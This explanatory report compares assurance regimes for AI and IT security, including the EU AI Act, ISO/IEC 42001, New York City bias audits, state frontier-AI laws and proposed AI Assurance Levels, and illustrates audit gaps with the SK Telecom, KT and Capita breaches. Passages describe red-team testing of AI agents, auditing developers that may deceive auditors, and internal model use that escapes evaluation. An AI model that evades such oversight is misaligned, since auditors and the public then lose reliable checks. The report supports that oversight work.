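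Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators assess their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exemptions. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is as safe as one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get adequate access, which may include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures.

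The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines evaluators as independent if they don't depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and the company doesn't control their conclusions. To use the first exemption, a company compares its new model with a "safe reference model". The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The company must also not know of any other difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

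A reference model can be one that has been through the full process or was on sale before the code came out in July 2025. The company must also know the model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The company makes the comparison itself. The exemption should be easiest to use for smaller or cheaper models, since a company's most capable new model will usually score higher than its predecessors.

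The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model for evaluation, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the AI Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. The maximum fine is again the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes. The Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice", and says it may use its formal powers if the discussions are not enough.

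### The international standard for AI management

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management system standard like ISO/IEC 27001, but for AI. An organisation chooses a scope, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and selects controls. The standard lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out.

Certification follows the same route and three-year cycle as for ISO/IEC 27001. A certificate for Tarn's recruitment tool would show that Tarn had a process for finding and handling bias, but not how much bias the tool had. It also wouldn't give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. European standards bodies are writing a separate quality management standard for that purpose.

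Certifiers were already issuing these certificates when ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for their work, came out in July 2025. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers. Audit teams must understand AI technology and its risks as well as management systems, and certifiers must plan enough time for each audit, but the standard doesn't require them to test models.

### New York City's bias audits

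Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An independent auditor must have examined the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

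The audit is mostly arithmetic. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the auditor divides the lower rate by the higher and reports an "impact ratio" of 0.7 for women. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. The auditor needs data on past candidates, or test data if there are too few past candidates, but doesn't need access to the model.

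The law sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. A Tarn customer that used the tool in New York would be responsible for having it audited, but Tarn could arrange one audit for several customers. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Researchers who looked for published audits found very few.

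### State laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. They must publish, follow and annually review a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people. With each new model, they must publish a report that includes the results of their risk assessments. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

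The law doesn't require an outside assessment. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, and the report for each model must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that it had used none. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to follow the framework or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required an annual independent audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

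New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows the Californian law and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It also relies on developers publishing frameworks and reporting to the state, and does not require audits. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

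### Licensed verifiers, a British profession and insurance

Some reformers want governments to license private bodies to check AI developers. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as a low risk of serious harm, and each licensed body would work out how to test for them. Developers could choose which body checked them. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate such bodies. The original version gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, which would have been their main reason to take part. The bill stalled in committee that year, but Fathom, an American non-profit, still promotes the idea under the name "independent verification organisations".

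Britain is starting with the people who assess AI systems. In September 2025 its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance. The department planned to bring together interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills assessors need, and work out what information firms should give them. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The roadmap doesn't require any company to have its AI assessed.

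In the United States, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has combined a standard, an audit and an insurance policy. Its standard, AIUC-1, is for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software. An approved auditor checks the company's controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, give harmful answers or take actions it shouldn't. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests at least every three months. Insurers can use the results to decide whether to cover the agent and at what price. A company that fails may lose its certificate and find insurance harder to get, but it doesn't face a fine.

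### Four levels of assurance for frontier AI

An "audit" could be three weeks of testing through a company's public interface or several years of inspections. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits of frontier AI developers. They define frontier AI as models and systems no more than a year behind the best. Some of the authors work for organisations that could do or use these audits, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, and AIUC.

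At AAL-1, a small team spends a few weeks or months testing one system from the outside, with some safeguards switched off, and reading a limited set of internal documents. The team can conclude that it found no evidence of a particular danger, such as reliable help with novel cyberattacks. It can't rule out abilities that take more skill to bring out, and it largely trusts what the company tells it. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields wouldn't call this an audit, but they recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.

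An AAL-2 audit takes months and relies mainly on evidence that the auditors gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff and read the records of decisions to release models. They also check that the model they examined is the one customers are using. They can conclude, for example, that the company's test results are reproducible and that it followed its own release rules. They could catch carelessness or selectively chosen results, but could miss a secret training run or a determined fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level for the most advanced developers, and in January 2026 they expected it to be feasible by mid-2026.

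At AAL-3, several auditors monitor the company for years. They have full access to its models and can examine any system or decision. They can conclude that there are no large training runs they don't know about, and their certification automatically weakens when something important changes. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can. Auditors at that level could confirm that the company had kept to an agreed limit even if it had spent heavily to deceive them, which might be necessary to verify a treaty between the United States and China.

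Neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, partly because the tools are immature. To show that a company has no hidden model, auditors have to account for how all its computing power is used. This requires records that the company can't forge and, at AAL-4, chips that can prove what they have run. Auditors also need a way to study valuable models without exposing them to theft. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a system that keeps each side's secrets hidden from the other, but only on small models not in commercial use.

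The institutions needed for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are also missing. AAL-3 requires accredited auditors who are paid by someone other than the company they audit, and a body that can inspect their work. AAL-4 would probably need governments to take part. Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain. They also gave rough cost estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

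### The regimes side by side

The table leaves out the British roadmap and the proposals for licensed verifiers, which don't yet require or offer any particular assessment.

| Regime | Who assesses | What they assess | Access | How often | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most Annex III systems (from December 2027) | The provider | Its own AI system and quality management | Its own documents | Before sale and after a substantial modification | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
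| EU AI Act, biometric systems (from December 2027) | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied standards or specifications | The same | For a notified body: documents, data and premises; the model as a last resort | The same, plus periodic audits by the notified body | The same |
| EU AI Act, regulated products (from August 2028) | Depends on the product law; often a notified body | The product, including its AI | Depends on the product law, with some AI Act powers added | Depends on the product law | The same |
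| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The provider, with outside evaluators under the voluntary code; the AI Office can also evaluate | The model and its systemic risks | "Adequate" access for evaluators; the AI Office can demand access | Before release, with continuing checks afterwards | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; withdrawal of the model |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification body | AI management system | Documents, records and staff | Yearly surveillance; renewal usually every three years | Loss of certificate |
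| New York City Local Law 144 | Independent auditor | Bias in a hiring tool's results | Data on past candidates, or test data | Yearly | Up to $1,500 per violation, counted daily |
| California SB 53 | The developer; no outside assessor required | Catastrophic risks | Set by the developer | With each new model; yearly review of the framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer; no outside assessor required | Catastrophic risks | Set by the developer | Similar to California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
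| AIUC-1 | Approved auditor and testers | An AI agent and the company's controls | Company records and the working agent | Tests every three months; yearly certificate | Loss of certificate; possibly of insurance |
| AI Assurance Levels (proposed) | Independent auditors | One system at AAL-1, up to the whole company | Outside testing at AAL-1, up to full access | From a few weeks to continuous | None proposed; higher levels can be downgraded |

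## Systems the certificate does not cover

In most certification schemes, the applicant decides which of its systems the assessor will examine. Leaving some out can be sensible, since a customer choosing a payroll supplier has little reason to care about the supplier's meeting-room booking system. But an attacker can start from any system within reach, including one the assessor never examined. Old, neglected systems are often the easiest to break into, and also the ones a firm would least like to show an assessor.

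### How a firm draws the boundary

An applicant for ISO/IEC 27001 certification writes a scope statement and a statement of applicability. The scope statement names the services, sites and departments that the management system covers. The firm must consider how these connect to everything outside the scope, but it can still certify a single office or product. The statement of applicability lists which of the standard's 93 reference controls the firm uses and gives reasons for leaving out the rest. A firm that writes no software, for example, can leave out the controls on secure coding. The scope appears on the certificate, usually in a sentence or so, but customers have to ask for the statement of applicability.

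In a SOC 2 audit, the firm's description of its system sets the boundary, and suppliers are the main complication. The firm can include a supplier, in which case the auditor also tests the supplier's controls. It can also "carve out" the supplier, as ANS Group did with Microsoft Azure, and for that supplier the report lists only the controls the firm assumes are in place. Carving out suppliers is practical because Microsoft could hardly admit a separate auditor for every customer. But a reader who wants to assess the whole system has to get Microsoft's own report, check that it covers the right services and dates, and see which suppliers Microsoft carved out.

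PCI DSS gives firms the least choice over what the assessment covers. It includes every system that stores, processes or transmits card data (the "cardholder data environment"), and any system that connects to that environment or could affect its security. A firm's whole network is in scope unless the firm separates the payment systems from the rest, so that someone who hacks an office laptop can't reach the payment servers. The firm must then test at least once a year that the separation works.

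### An attack through an excluded system

Suppose a firm called Tarn Payroll leaves an old reporting tool out of the scope of its SOC 2 audit, although two customers still use it. Every night the tool copies figures from the main payroll database, which is in scope. It logs in with its own database account, and the password is in a settings file on the tool's server.

An attacker scanning the internet finds the tool's login page and recognises a version with a known flaw. Tarn never fixed the flaw because it was planning to retire the tool. The attacker uses it to run commands on the server, reads the database password from the settings file, and logs in to the payroll database from a machine that normally connects to it. Tarn requires multi-factor authentication only for people, and this is a software account, so the password is enough. Disk encryption doesn't help either, because the database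 decrypts records for any account with permission to read them. Within a week the attacker has copied every customer's salary data.

The auditor could have tested every control in scope and correctly found that they all worked. A thorough auditor might still have caught the problem by requesting a list of every account on the payroll database and asking about the one that belonged to an unfamiliar tool. Under rules like PCI DSS, the tool would have been in scope because it connects to the database.

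### SK Telecom

The breach at SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, was worse than Tarn's in one respect, because the most sensitive data was itself outside the firm's ISMS-P certificate. The Asia Business Daily reports that the certificate covered only customer services such as T World and T Membership. The attackers targeted the home subscriber servers, which confirm the identity of each phone that joins the network.

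The attackers got in on 6 August 2021 through a server on a management network that was connected to the internet, where they found unencrypted usernames and passwords for other servers. By December they had reached the subscriber servers and installed BPFDoor, a program that gives an intruder a hidden way back in, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government*, a news story on the official investigation. They stayed for more than three years. On 18 April 2025 they copied 9.82 gigabytes of SIM card data from three subscriber servers, including the records of every subscriber.

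The attackers met almost no obstacles inside SK Telecom's network. South Korea's privacy regulator, PIPC, found that the company ran its internet-facing, management and core systems as a single network. Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion Won* (2025) gives the regulator's other findings. The management servers could connect to the subscriber servers unnecessarily, and the subscriber servers released personal data without requiring a password. In November 2016 the company installed an operating system with a serious flaw that had been the subject of a security alert a month earlier. It did not apply the available patch until April 2025. It also stored 26 million SIM authentication keys unencrypted, although a criminal could use them to clone SIM cards. Its two main competitors had encrypted theirs since 2011 and 2014.

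SK Telecom had a good opportunity to catch the intruders in February 2022, when a server restarted abnormally and staff investigated without telling the authorities. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* (2025) quotes a vice minister who said that staff checked one of six logs, and that the other five could have revealed the malware. PIPC was more critical, finding that the company had confirmed that month that hackers had accessed a subscriber server, and still did not look for further malware.

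A wider certificate might have helped. The unencrypted keys, the missing patch and the undivided network were fairly obvious weaknesses, and an assessor who checked the subscriber servers against the scheme's criteria should have found at least one of them. *SKT Core Servers in Management Blind Spot*, another Asia Business Daily story, reports that the hacked servers had also gone three years without a government-led inspection or penetration test. The state inspects critical infrastructure, but operators propose which of their systems count, and these servers were not on the list.

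PIPC also found that the company's privacy officer did not know how the network handled personal data. Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Commission Holds Plenary Session on the 27th* (2025) quotes the regulator's chair, Koh Haksoo, as saying that the officer could in principle oversee the network but that the role had become very limited in practice. The certificate's scope may have followed this division of responsibility, since nobody is likely to suggest certifying how the network handles personal data when the people in charge of privacy are not responsible for the network.

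Scope may not be the whole explanation, though. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Hunki* (2025) notes that SK Telecom also held an ISMS certificate, the security-only version of the scheme. The reported limit to T World and T Membership concerns the ISMS-P certificate. Ko and colleagues list major internet providers among the firms that must have ISMS, so that certificate may well have covered parts of the network. If it covered the subscriber servers, assessors had the chance to find these weaknesses and missed them.

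PIPC fined SK Telecom 134.8 billion won, and the company sued in January 2026 to overturn the fine, according to The Korea Times' *SK Telecom files lawsuit to revoke record $91 mil. fine* (2026). An ISMS-P certificate can reduce such a fine, but SK Telecom got no reduction because its certificate didn't cover the hacked systems. The regulator also ordered the company to get the affected network ISMS-P certified, according to MLex, a regulatory news service, and CyberInsider reports that the deadline was three months.

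### KT and Coupang

A second South Korean carrier, KT, had the same gap in its certification. In July 2026 PIPC (2026) announced a fine of 54 billion won for a breach that began with femtocells, small base stations that KT installs in homes and businesses where the signal is weak. Hackers copied the credentials of lost KT femtocells into their own devices. KT's systems accepted these devices as genuine for nearly a year, until September 2025, partly because the credentials were valid for ten years and KT didn't restrict which internet addresses could connect. When customers' phones connected to the rogue devices, the hackers intercepted payment codes. They took about 240 million won from 368 people and exposed the data of 16,647. KT's ISMS-P certificate covered some of its IT services, and PIPC recommended extending it to the telecom network.

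PIPC also found malware on 38 servers in KT's IT service network, which contained the certified services. It didn't say whether any of the 38 supported a certified service, and KT had deleted some of the logs. But the finding makes it harder to blame the uncertified network alone. Coupang is an even clearer counterexample, because the retailer was breached even though its certificate covered all "Coupang services". A wide scope gives the assessor a chance to find the weakness, but the assessor still has to look in the right place and test properly.

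### What an AI management certificate covers

In April 2024, SK Telecom announced that it had been certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI. By then the hackers had been in its network for more than two and a half years. The certificate wasn't wrong, because it covered how the company manages AI. Neither was an earlier ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which Asia Business Daily reported was for public cloud operations and related services. But a customer who saw both logos might reasonably have concluded that SK Telecom was good at security in general.

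Even when a model is in scope, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the company's processes, not the model itself. When Amazon Web Services announced its certificate in November 2024, it named four services, including Bedrock, which lets customers use models from several developers. The certificate covers how Amazon manages Bedrock, so a customer who uses another company's model through Bedrock can't infer anything from the certificate about how that company trained or tested the model.

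An assessment can also cover only some of a system's risks. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, assessed an emotion recognition system themselves, using a German catalogue with six dimensions, including fairness, transparency and security. They examined only fairness and reliability because they had no time for other dimensions that carried the same medium level of risk. They stated this clearly, but a company advertising its results may not.

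### Providers that classify their own systems

Under the EU AI Act, the provider makes the first judgement about whether a system is high-risk. A system in one of the sensitive areas on the Act's list can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its assessment. Tarn's recruitment tool couldn't qualify for the exemption because it profiles people by ranking job applicants, and systems that profile people are excluded. A tool that only converted CVs into a standard layout probably could.

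*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes ways firms could obey the letter of the EU AI Act while defeating its purpose. A firm might argue that the Act doesn't cover its product, claim an exemption such as the one for scientific research, or place the product in a category with lighter duties. Firms have a considerable incentive to do this. The paper cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs.

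The loopholes Yew and colleagues describe don't all look equally promising. They suggest that a firm could add a "human veneer", a person who formally makes each decision, and then argue that its software isn't autonomous enough to be an AI system. But the Act's definition expressly includes systems that produce recommendations, so Tarn would struggle to escape the Act by having a recruiter click "approve" on each ranking. Yew and colleagues acknowledge there was little evidence yet of firms doing any of this, and they rely on comparisons with other laws. The self-assessed exemption seems the more serious problem, because a provider can use it in good faith and still be wrong. The authorities can ask for the provider's reasoning, but they have to know which systems to ask about.

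### Models used inside the company

Suppose an AI developer finishes training a model in March and its engineers start using it to write code and run experiments. Outside evaluators test it in May, and the public gets it in June. The evaluators can report accurately on the version they tested, with the safeguards meant for the public. But for two months engineers may have been using a version that had fewer safeguards and could access the company's code and computers. The evaluators and anyone who read their report could miss an accident or theft during that time.

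Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake, treating an assessment of one part as if it covered the whole, an "abstraction error." In their view, risk comes from the interaction of a company's digital systems, its computing hardware and the way it governs itself, and a model can cause harm without ever being released. They therefore want auditors to examine companies as a whole, including internal use of models, information security and how managers make safety decisions. SK Telecom's case strongly supports this approach. If an AI company's network were as open as SK Telecom's, a thief might be able to copy its best model even if that model had done well in its safety tests.

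California's SB 53 already covers more than released models. It requires developers to send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but it does not require anyone outside the company to check those summaries.

### Wider audits and their cost

The cheapest remedy is to state the scope where readers will see it. ISO certificates already do this, but a reader who sees a firm's customer website named there may not realize that the network behind it is excluded. Certificates would be more useful if they also listed the important systems left out, especially any that connect to those in scope. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to follow a standard structure that states its scope and level of assurance. This would help corporate buyers who have time to read the report, but would do little for SK Telecom's subscribers, few of whom check certificates before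 choosing a phone company.

A regulator can also set the scope itself, and South Korea is moving to do so. Digital Today reports that ISMS-P will become compulsory for key systems that process personal data, including those of mobile carriers. This takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Yulchon's *Amendments to the Personal Information Protection Act* (2026), a law firm's summary. PIPC already describes KT's home subscriber server as a personal data processing system, so the new rule should cover the kind of server that SK Telecom left out. But the power to set scope only helps if regulators use it. The government could already review and adjust the operators' lists of critical infrastructure, and SK Telecom's subscriber servers were still missing from them.

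The most thorough remedy is to audit the whole organisation, but that is expensive. After the SK Telecom breach, investigators took nearly two months and six rounds of inspection to check all 42,605 of the company's servers. Few companies would pay for that every year. Sampling is cheaper but could easily miss an intruder. Malware turned up on only 28 of the servers, so an auditor who picked 100 at random would have had about a 6% chance of including an infected one. A wider scope with the same budget also means less time for each system, and a small firm might give up on certification altogether.

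An audit can cover the whole organisation without examining every machine equally. The auditor can start from the data or model that would do most harm if stolen, and trace every route by which someone could reach it. At SK Telecom that would have meant starting with the subscriber servers and working back to the management network and the internet. The auditor would look for missing protections rather than malware, so the audit wouldn't depend on picking one of the 28 infected servers. Firms could still reduce the cost of the audit by excluding systems, as they can under PCI DSS, if they separated those systems from the rest and showed that the separation worked. Separating them would also make the firm safer.

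Brundage and colleagues accept that individual audits of AI companies may concentrate on particular areas, as long as audits across the industry together cover every area. That would spread the cost, but someone would have to keep track of the areas no auditor had examined.

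## Documents accepted in place of tests, and findings left unrepaired

When a system is in scope, the assessor still needs evidence that its controls work. A policy or a screenshot takes minutes to check, while a proper test can take days and may disrupt the service. An assessor who relies on the quicker evidence can miss serious weaknesses. Firms can also test their systems well and then fail to fix the weaknesses they find, as the British outsourcing company Capita did before hackers stole 6.6 million people's data in 2023.

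### Stronger and weaker evidence

*AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing listed companies' financial controls, ranks four ways of testing a control. From weakest evidence to strongest, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and independently performing the control again. Under the standard, which is set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), asking staff is not enough on its own to show that a control works. SOC 2 auditors use the same four methods. Security testers can also attack the system, looking for any way in instead of checking one control at a time.

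At Tarn Payroll, the invented software firm, IT is supposed to close a leaver's account within a day. An assessor could check that in several ways, from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What the assessor does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Reads the rule | Whether anyone follows it |
| Screenshot | Looks at a picture of one closed account | Every other account |
| Sampled records | Compares leaving dates with closing dates for eight of the 20 leavers | The other 12 leavers |
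| Re-performed check | Exports all live accounts and compares them with the current staff list | A password that several people share |
| Attack | Tries to get in using what a former engineer would know | Any route the testers don't try |

Only the attack is likely to expose the administrator password that Tarn's engineers share and never change, but it wouldn't show how often IT closes accounts late. A good audit therefore needs several kinds of evidence. The PCAOB lets auditors combine methods and expects more evidence where a failure would be more serious.

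The PCAOB notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it is working. For example, an assessor who finds that one former employee can still log in knows the control has failed at least once, but learns very little about the others from finding one who can't.

### How much a sample can miss

Suppose 1,000 people leave a large firm in a year, and the firm fails to remove access for 5% of them. Those 50 people could still log in, but an auditor who checks a random sample of 25 leavers would have about a 28% chance (0.95^25) of finding no failures.

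| Share of removals that fail | Chance that 25 records show no failure | Chance with 60 records | Chance with 300 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 55% | 5% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% | Almost none |
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% | Almost none |

A sample of 25 with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 11%, with 95% confidence. Small firms aren't much easier to check this way. If one of Tarn's 20 leavers had kept access, an auditor who checked eight of them at random would have had a 60% chance of missing that person.

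Samples like these make more sense for financial audits than for security audits. If 1% of expense claims contain an error, the company has probably lost a small amount of money. If 1% of former administrators can still log in, one of them may be able to copy the whole customer database. The PCAOB's rule that a control can be effective without working every time is reasonable for expense claims but riskier for administrator accounts.

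The arithmetic also assumes that the auditor picks at random and that the firm can't correct the sampled records before the auditor checks them. Often the auditor doesn't need a sample, because software can compare the full staff list with the full account list in seconds, whether 20 people have left the firm or 20,000. Sampling is still necessary for things a person has to read or judge, such as whether a manager had a good reason to approve someone's access.

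### A flawed shop that passed

In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) tested assessors by building an online shop full of known security flaws and asking scanning vendors to certify it under PCI DSS. These vendors probe a merchant's website over the internet and are the only outside assessors that most merchants need.

The shop ran on OpenCart, free software that real merchants use, and had customer accounts, a shopping cart and a dummy payment service. The researchers planted 35 flaws. Six concerned stored data, such as card security codes kept in the database, and no outside scan could detect them. The PCI council's rules required a merchant to fix 26 of the other 29 before a vendor could certify it.

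The researchers used six vendors, four of which the council had approved. Prices ranged from under $250 to $2,995 a year. Each vendor first scanned the shop with every flaw in place. The researchers then fixed only what the vendor insisted on, ordered another scan, and counted the flaws that remained when the shop passed.

| Vendor | Approved by the council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
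|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

All six vendors certified a shop that still had serious flaws. Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because they used the same scanning system, although one cost $2,995 a year and the other $495.

None of the vendors noticed that the shop let customers send their login details unencrypted, or that both login pages were open to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a form. These flaws can be hard to find from outside. Rahaman and colleagues also tried four general website scanners, and only one found either of the injection flaws. The payment card vendors had tried to find flaws, each sending the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests.

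Vendors have less excuse for the flaws they found and then ignored. All six noticed that the shop's database accepted connections from the internet, which meant automatic failure under the council's rules, but only two insisted on a fix. The strictest vendor made a different mistake when it required the researchers to fix an injection flaw that didn't exist.

Next, the researchers wrote a gentler scanner that wouldn't disrupt a working website, and ran it on 1,203 real sites that take card payments. At least one flaw that should have prevented certification turned up on 86% of them. That figure somewhat overstates the danger, because the most common flaw, at 63% of sites, was loading scripts without checking that nobody had altered them, which helps an attacker only if they can also tamper with a script. More worryingly, 14% of sites allowed sensitive information to travel unencrypted, and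 5% left a database port open to the internet. The researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because banks require one, but they couldn't confirm it.

The PCI council took the findings seriously and passed the paper to the companies that run its test sites, where vendors must pass a test before the council approves them. It told the researchers that it keeps changing these sites so that vendors can't learn the answers, and that it warns or removes vendors after customers complain. It also said that some flaws are hard to detect without probing a live site too aggressively.

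The experiment dates from 2019 and covered only six vendors, so today's scans may be better. It also didn't test on-site audits, which can examine much more. But even better scanners couldn't check most of what small merchants promise. The longest self-assessment questionnaire for merchants had 340 questions, and Rahaman and colleagues judged that a scanner could automatically check the answers to only 31 of them.

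### The warnings at Capita

Capita, which runs hundreds of pension schemes, carried out 139 penetration tests in the year to March 2023. In these tests, testers try to break into a system and report the weaknesses they find. The *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes how hackers still broke into Capita's systems.

When an administrator logs in to a Windows computer, the computer keeps a scrambled copy of the password in memory. An intruder who controls the computer can steal that copy and use it to log in elsewhere as the administrator. The standard defence is to let the most powerful accounts log in only to the few servers that need them, but Capita let them log in to ordinary servers too. Its testers reported this in August 2022 and again in January and February 2023, and recommended the standard defence.

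Capita fixed the January finding on 22 March 2023, the day the hackers got in. The August finding was still unfixed. Neither repair would have protected the rest of the company, because each report covered only one part of it. Capita told the regulator that "holistic analysis of pen test reports is not possible" because its business units manage their own tests. But Capita's rules required the units to send every report to a central security office, which was supposed to record the weaknesses and track the repairs.

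As far as the ICO could establish, nobody had ever run a penetration test on the systems the hackers stole data from. Capita said those systems didn't meet its criteria for one. The criteria didn't include how sensitive the data was, although most of the affected business units held information such as health records.

Capita also had an early warning of the attack itself. At 07:52 on 22 March an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file, and eight minutes later Capita's security software raised an alert. The software graded the alert "high", the second most serious of four levels, although the regulator thought it should have been critical. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour, but took 58 hours to isolate the computer. The hackers had taken over an administrator account in less than five hours, so they no longer depended on that computer. They began copying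 data on 29 March and launched ransomware two days later.

Capita objected that its software had automatically stopped the malicious file from running. The ICO replied that the file had run long enough to install other malware, and concluded that a response within four hours would probably have prevented the theft. Such delays were normal at Capita, which often had only one analyst on a shift and had met its target for fewer than 30% of these alerts in every month since November 2022.

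It isn't clear that this was also a failure of certification. The ICO calls Capita "an accredited organisation" under ISO 27001 and found that it fell short of the standard's provisions on fixing technical weaknesses and responding to alerts. But the ICO doesn't give the certificate's scope or dates, so it may not have covered the breached systems or been valid at the time. Without those details, the case is evidence only of what happens when a company ignores its own findings.

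An assessor who had asked Capita for proof of penetration testing could have received 139 reports. The assessor would have learned more by picking one serious finding, asking where else in the company the same weakness existed, and checking whether anyone had fixed it there. The ICO accepted that restricting administrator accounts across such a large network was complex and potentially expensive. But Capita, with Microsoft's help, set up the basics of those restrictions while recovering from the attack. The Pensions Regulator's *Capita cyber security incident* (2024) gives the estimated cost of the attack to Capita as £25 million, and the company later agreed to pay a £14 million fine.

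### Tests that imitate attackers

Britain's financial regulators have the most important banks and other financial firms tested by people who imitate real attackers. They have used this scheme, called CBEST, since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. Specialists study who might attack a particular firm and how those attackers work, and testers then try the same methods on the firm's live systems. The regulators see the results and can press the firm to make repairs, whereas nobody outside Capita was following up its test reports.

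Regulators' published summaries of the test findings suggest that even closely supervised banks neglect the basics. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* highlights slow patching and weak controls on who can log in. Rowe, in *Bank of England on cyber defences*, quotes the regulators' warning that quick fixes often leave "underlying weaknesses unaddressed". Capita's repair in March 2023 fits that warning, because it dealt with the weakness in one part of the business and left it elsewhere.

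The Bank of England calls CBEST "highly effective", but it is judging its own scheme. The summaries are good evidence that the tests find real weaknesses, but poor evidence on whether tested banks have fewer breaches. The same problems appear every year, which may mean that banks don't fix them or that the regulators tested different banks each time.

The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required the financial firms that regulators select to undergo this kind of test at least every three years. These tests are expensive and need skilled people, so they would be hard to extend to every firm that wants a certificate.

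South Korea is trying to add technical tests to an ordinary certification scheme. Asia Business Daily's *Comprehensive Overhaul of Information Security Certification Program* describes the plan, which the government announced in April 2026 after the breaches at certified telecoms and internet companies. Before the main assessment, assessors will check whether a firm meets the most important criteria. They will then do more penetration testing and ask staff to demonstrate controls live. A dedicated team will also look for weaknesses in the firms whose failure would affect the most people.

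A live demonstration is much better evidence than a policy document. SK Telecom's subscriber servers released personal data without requiring a password. An assessor could have discovered this by asking an engineer to retrieve a record. But firms can rehearse a demonstration, so the assessor needs to choose what the firm demonstrates. The government planned to introduce the stricter tier of certification in 2027, and judging whether the changes work will take some years of breach data.

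Customers could also read too much into a successful defence. Testers usually have weeks, a fixed budget and rules against causing damage, while SK Telecom's attackers had more than three years. Suppose half of all firms like Tarn have a weakness that a competent criminal could exploit, and testers find it 70% of the time. A clean report is then valuable because it cuts the risk by more than half, but 23% of the firms that receive one could still be broken into.

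A clean test result means even less if the testers never attacked the most dangerous system. Their report should therefore list what they attacked, what they knew in advance, how long they had and which methods they were not allowed to use.

### How far AI assessors rely on the developer

Many AI assessments depend on the weaker kinds of evidence in the table for Tarn. For example, self-assessment under the EU AI Act and certification to ISO/IEC 42001 rely mainly on documents and records.

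Outside evaluators test the most advanced models, but often with little inside information. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a developer's own tests or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. Some developers give evaluators more access under private contracts, but can then influence what the evaluators test, when they test it and what they publish.

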